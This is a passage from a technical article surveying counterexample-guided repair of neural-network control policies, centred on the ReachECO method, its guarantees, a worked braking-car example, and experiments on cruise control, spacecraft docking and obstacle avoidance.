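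Because the MPC plans ahead, its outputs can correct actions taken well before the violation. Keeping the old data helps the network retain its correct behavior.

The task was to steer a simulated car or quadrotor along a path without straying too far from it. Within its 25-round limit, the loop succeeded on 20 of 25 paths for the car and 24 of 25 for the quadrotor. Only four of the 44 successes took more than five rounds.

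Success here means that the search found no more violations, which is not a proof, so the quality of the search matters. On ten quadrotor networks from the middle of training, 250 random runs found no violations, while the gradient search found between 7 and 47 failing runs for each network. A loop that relied on random runs would have stopped with a faulty policy. The labels have no guarantee either, since the MPC ignored disturbances and the boundary of the permitted region. Clavière and colleagues tuned the MPC's cost function by trial and error until the MPC followed the paths well enough.

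### Repair with a safety critic

An MPC needs a model of the dynamics, but a reinforcement learner may have only a simulator, which gives no gradient to show how an action affects safety many steps later. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024), David Boetius and Stefan Leue propose learning this effect with a safety critic, a network that estimates how safe the rest of a run will be. Their algorithm treats safety at each counterexample as a constraint, penalizes violations, and uses the critic to compute the gradient.

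However, the critic may wrongly rate a counterexample as safe. The constraint then appears to hold already, so the policy does not change and the verifier can return the same counterexample forever. The algorithm therefore repairs the critic and the policy together. The paper contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often this works.

### When counterexample-guided repair ends

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse the loop in its simplest form. Each round finds the best-performing weights that satisfy the specification at every counterexample so far, then asks the verifier for another. If the loop ends, its result is also an optimum of the full repair problem. Whether it ends depends on the model and on the verifier:

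| Model and inputs | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, inputs in a bounded region with flat sides | worst violation | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, inputs in a box | worst violation | yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | worst violation | unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | worst violation | no |
| Any model | any violation | no |

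For a linear model, the worst violation is always at a corner of the input region. The region has finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually runs out of new counterexamples. For a neural network, the worst violation can be anywhere in the region and can move after each repair.

The proof for the last row uses a model with a single parameter, and the same argument works for the braking car. Suppose the policy starts to brake θ metres from the wall, the stopping distance can be up to 40 m, and each repair chooses the smallest θ that is safe for every counterexample found so far. A verifier that returns the worst violation reports the 40 m case immediately, and one repair is enough. A verifier that returns any violation might report stopping distances of 6.7 m, 10 m, 12 m, 13.3 m and so on, with the increases shrinking so that θ never reaches 20 m. The policy then never becomes safe,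 even though every counterexample is real and every repair removes the one it was given.

This did not cause trouble in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired image classifiers and networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Accepting any violation usually made repair faster, because finding the worst one took more time than was saved by needing fewer rounds. But the specifications for these networks concern a single pass through the network. In a closed loop, repair must also determine how many steps before the violation the policy should have acted differently.

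### ReachECO step by step

ReachECO works only on policies that have one action per cell of a grid, like Trainify's. Kresse and colleagues use a type of policy from *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025). Gradient descent can train these policies, but they compile into a Boolean circuit made mostly of small lookup tables. On five simulated robot tasks, including Humanoid, the policies earned returns competitive with those of ordinary networks.

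The repair alternates between verification and search:

1. Move boxes of possible states forward from the start set, and cut them at the cell borders so that each box has a single action.
2. Stop when a box fails. This happens if the system could become unsafe before the next decision, or if the next box touches the known part of the losing set. At first, this part may contain only the unsafe states.
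3. Try other actions for the failing box. If none is safe, go back to the box it came from and look for two safe steps in a row, then go back again and look for three, and so on. An action counts only if every box it can lead to also has a safe continuation.
4. Store all the safe continuations found as a requirement on the policy. Then choose one action for each cell so that the policy meets the new requirement and the earlier ones, with as little change to the original as possible.
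5. Resume verification from the earliest step that the change affects. Stop at the chosen horizon, or earlier if the next boxes all lie within the current ones, which proves safety for unlimited time.

Requirements can conflict. For example, the policy cannot both brake in a cell to avoid a wall ahead and hold speed in the same cell to avoid a truck close behind. A constraint solver first looks for other stored continuations that avoid the conflict. If there are none, ReachECO moves a conflicting requirement back another step, where a different action may keep the system out of that cell. ReachECO returns "unknown" if requirements that already begin at step 0 conflict with each other, since they cannot move back any further, or if no safe continuation exists from step 0.

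The set of boxes known to be losing can grow during the search. When every available action from a box leads entirely into that set, the box becomes part of the set, and later searches can stop when they reach the box.

Like BBReach, ReachECO's verifier merges boxes to save time. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the step without merging and leaves the policy unchanged if the violation disappears.

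### Repairing the braking car

In a simplified version of the braking-car example, the policy decides once a second whether to hold the car's speed or brake at 5 m/s². The car starts 72 to 80 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Each cell covers 10 m of distance and a single speed. The original policy brakes only within 30 m of the wall, which is too late at this speed.

| Step | Original policy | After first repair | After second repair |
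|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72–80 m at 20 m/s | 72–80 m at 20 m/s | 72–80 m at 20 m/s |
| 1 | 52–60 m at 20 m/s | 52–60 m at 20 m/s | 52–60 m at 20 m/s |
| 2 | 32–40 m at 20 m/s | 32–40 m at 20 m/s | 34.5–42.5 m at 15 m/s |
| 3 | 12–20 m at 20 m/s | 14.5–22.5 m at 15 m/s | 22–27.5 m at 10 m/s, or 25–27.5 m at 15 m/s |
| 4 | can hit the wall | 2–10 m at 10 m/s | 14.5–20 m at 5 m/s, or 12.5–15 m at 10 m/s |
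| 5 | – | can hit the wall | stopped at 12–17.5 m, or 5–7.5 m at 5 m/s |
| 6 | – | – | stopped at 12–17.5 m or 2.5–5 m |

The box at step 3 fails under the original policy, and neither action makes it safe. ReachECO goes back to step 2 and looks for two safe steps. Braking twice leaves the car 2 to 10 m from the wall, so the first repair makes the car brake at 30 to 40 m. But the car is still moving at 10 m/s, and verification fails again one step later than before.

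This time the search has to go back to step 1 and find four safe steps, which requires braking at 50 to 60 m. The next box, 34.5 to 42.5 m at 15 m/s, crosses a cell border at 40 m. Below 40 m the car must brake again at once, but above it the car can hold its speed for another second, as the original policy does, so that cell stays unchanged. All the cars eventually stop, and the proof then holds for unlimited time.

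The final repair changes only two cells. ReachECO removes changes in cells that the repaired policy does not visit, so it drops the first repair's change at 30 to 40 m, where the car never travels at 20 m/s. If the car had started at 32 to 40 m, the search would have reached step 0 without finding a way to stop, and ReachECO would have returned "unknown".

### Exact patches and ordinary networks

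In the circuit policy, the first layer already compares each state variable with a series of thresholds. The patch for "50 to 60 m at 20 m/s" therefore only has to check whether the distance is above 50 and not above 60, and do the same for speed. If all the conditions hold, it adds a stored correction to the output; otherwise it adds exactly zero. The patch runs in parallel with the policy and does not delay its decisions.

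An ordinary ReLU network cannot switch so sharply, because its output is a continuous function of its input. If it must brake fully at 50 m and hold its speed just beyond 60 m, it must pass through partial braking in between. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps this transition narrow by adding a small network whose output is the full correction inside a faulty region and fades to zero just outside it. They prove that if the slope is steep enough, the added network does not make a correct neighbouring region incorrect. But the proof covers only single input-output pairs, and in a closed loop a slightly different action can lead to a different sequence of states.

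REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions of a collision-avoidance network, and accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%. But the patches averaged 66 parameters per region, so together they added about 5,700 parameters to a network that had about 3,000.

Changing existing weights would avoid this growth, but good changes are hard to find. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a network can be made to meet its specification by changing at most k weights, each to a value from a finite list. It places this problem in a complexity class thought to be larger than NP and conjectures that the problem is among the hardest in that class.

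### Soundness, termination and completeness

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of ReachECO.

*Soundness* means that if ReachECO returns a policy with a horizon, no run from the start set becomes unsafe within that horizon. This assumes that the computed boxes contain every state the real system can reach, including between decisions. In tasks with a goal, a run that reaches the goal counts as finished, so the proof does not cover what happens afterwards.

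*Termination* means that ReachECO always ends, either with a policy or with "unknown". This guarantee assumes finitely many cells, actions and steps, and a solver that finds a joint choice of actions whenever one exists. Each failure produces a requirement that the current policy breaks, which rules that policy out. There are only finitely many policies, so ReachECO must eventually end. This argument does not apply to a neural network with real-valued weights, because the weights have infinitely many possible settings.

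The theorem rules out an endless loop but gives no useful limit on running time, because the number of possible policies can be enormous. For the two-dimensional car in the experiments, which has 40,000 cells and up to nine choices for each, that number has about 38,000 digits.

*Completeness* means that ReachECO finds a repair if one exists that the verifier could prove safe on the same grid. This guarantee holds if the search tries every action, or at least all the actions used by one such repair. An "unknown" result does not mean that no safe policy exists, because a safe policy may need smaller cells or a more precise verifier. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there may be too many actions to try.

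### Adaptive cruise control

In the first experiment, a car had to avoid hitting a car ahead that drove at constant speed. The five original policies crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved that they would never crash when starting from about 96% of the states in the tested range where a collision was still avoidable. The average return rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Safety and performance did not conflict here because each collision reduced the return by 2,000 points.

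Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with other ways to repair a policy. Some methods received the exact losing set, and others received only the set of unsafe states. Actions range from −1 to 1.

| Method | Policy | Losing set given | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | circuit | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning on counterexamples | circuit | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
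| Fine-tuning on counterexamples | ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE patches | ReLU network | yes | not checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, braking only | circuit | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Fine-tuning with a safety reward | ReLU network | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, since both methods repaired the same kind of policy with the same information. Fine-tuning changed the action almost everywhere, even though its training data included 100,000 safe examples of the original behaviour. But it ended with a proof, so it did not loop endlessly here. For the ReLU network, the average change was as small as with ReachECO, although that network was safer to begin with. REASSURE made the smallest changes, but the verifier could not handle the patched network.

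The result in the fifth row relied on more prior knowledge than the table shows. Without the losing set, some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead. With the 11 actions of the general search, that allows about 285 billion sequences, too many to search. Kresse and colleagues therefore limited the search to full braking, which a designer knows is the right response to a car ahead. The right response may be less obvious for other systems.

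On a smaller start set, where the general search was feasible, repair took 163 seconds when ReachECO learned none of the losing set, 29 seconds when it learned some of it, and 3 seconds with the exact losing set.

The task is also easier than real driving. The relative acceleration can reach 100 m/s², about ten times what an ordinary car's brakes achieve, so the car can stop from a closing speed of 20 m/s within 2 m.

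### Docking and the two-dimensional car

Mandal and colleagues trained a chain of certificates for the same docking task, covering start positions up to 11 m away. ReachECO proved that three policies dock safely from positions 70 to 120 m away in each of two directions, although only on one side of the target. The proof covers more than 850 steps.

| Policy | Safe runs before repair | Cells changed | Return before | Return after | Time |
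|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 3.066 | 3.066 | 0.25 h |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 2.994 | 2.994 | 0.38 h |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 3.003 | 3.060 | 1.09 h |

The patch changes the policy's behaviour in only 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the grid, but it nearly doubles the size of the circuit. Patching every risky cell, whether or not the spacecraft can reach it, would be simpler but would need roughly 20 times as much additional circuitry for this policy.

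In the last task, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original policy had no violations in 1,000 random runs, so it would have passed a statistical test that requires 459 clean runs. The verifier still found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Sampled runs almost never entered some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues do not know whether the original policy had a rare fault there or the violation was spurious.

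ReachECO produced a proof for each of the nine policies across the three tasks, including the one that needed no change. Nine policies are too few to estimate how often it would return "unknown" on other systems. None of the tasks had more than four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as the main challenge.

### Local repair or retraining

A local patch corrects only the faults the method has found, while retraining can also correct similar ones. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues measured this difference for policies that add up the outputs of many decision trees. They looked for faults, meaning decisions that lead from a state where the policy could still guarantee safety to one where it no longer can. They then compared two repairs for the same list of faults. The first forbids the faulty action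 only in the exact state where it occurred. The second makes the smallest possible changes to the values in the trees' leaves, and these changes also affect similar states.

In a car-following task, the policy was unsafe from 22.4% of the start states. The exact repair left that share unchanged, since fixing a single point is of little use when the state is continuous. The leaf repair, which is broader, reduced it to zero in the states tested. But the leaf repair can also make a policy worse at its task. In a block-stacking task, it removed the last 1.3% of unsafe start states, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 37%.

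ReachECO corrects whole cells, and its verifier covers every state reachable from the start set, so the corrections do not need to generalise within those states. Outside them, the policy keeps its original faults. The second docking policy passed verification without any change, yet it broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs that started on a circle 130 m from the target.

Restricting retraining can also reduce the damage it does. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) describes a search that tries random changes to the weights and rejects any that would make a protected start state fail. The search protects only a finite list of start states, whereas a patch that is zero outside its cell preserves the original action everywhere outside that cell.

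Local repair has another advantage when the specification changes after deployment, because most of the old proof may still be usable. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) tests this by adding obstacles to a system that already has a barrier certificate. In one benchmark with five possible obstacles, training a policy and certificate from scratch took about 25 minutes for one obstacle and failed for the other four. Local repair succeeded for all five, in 14 to 68 seconds.
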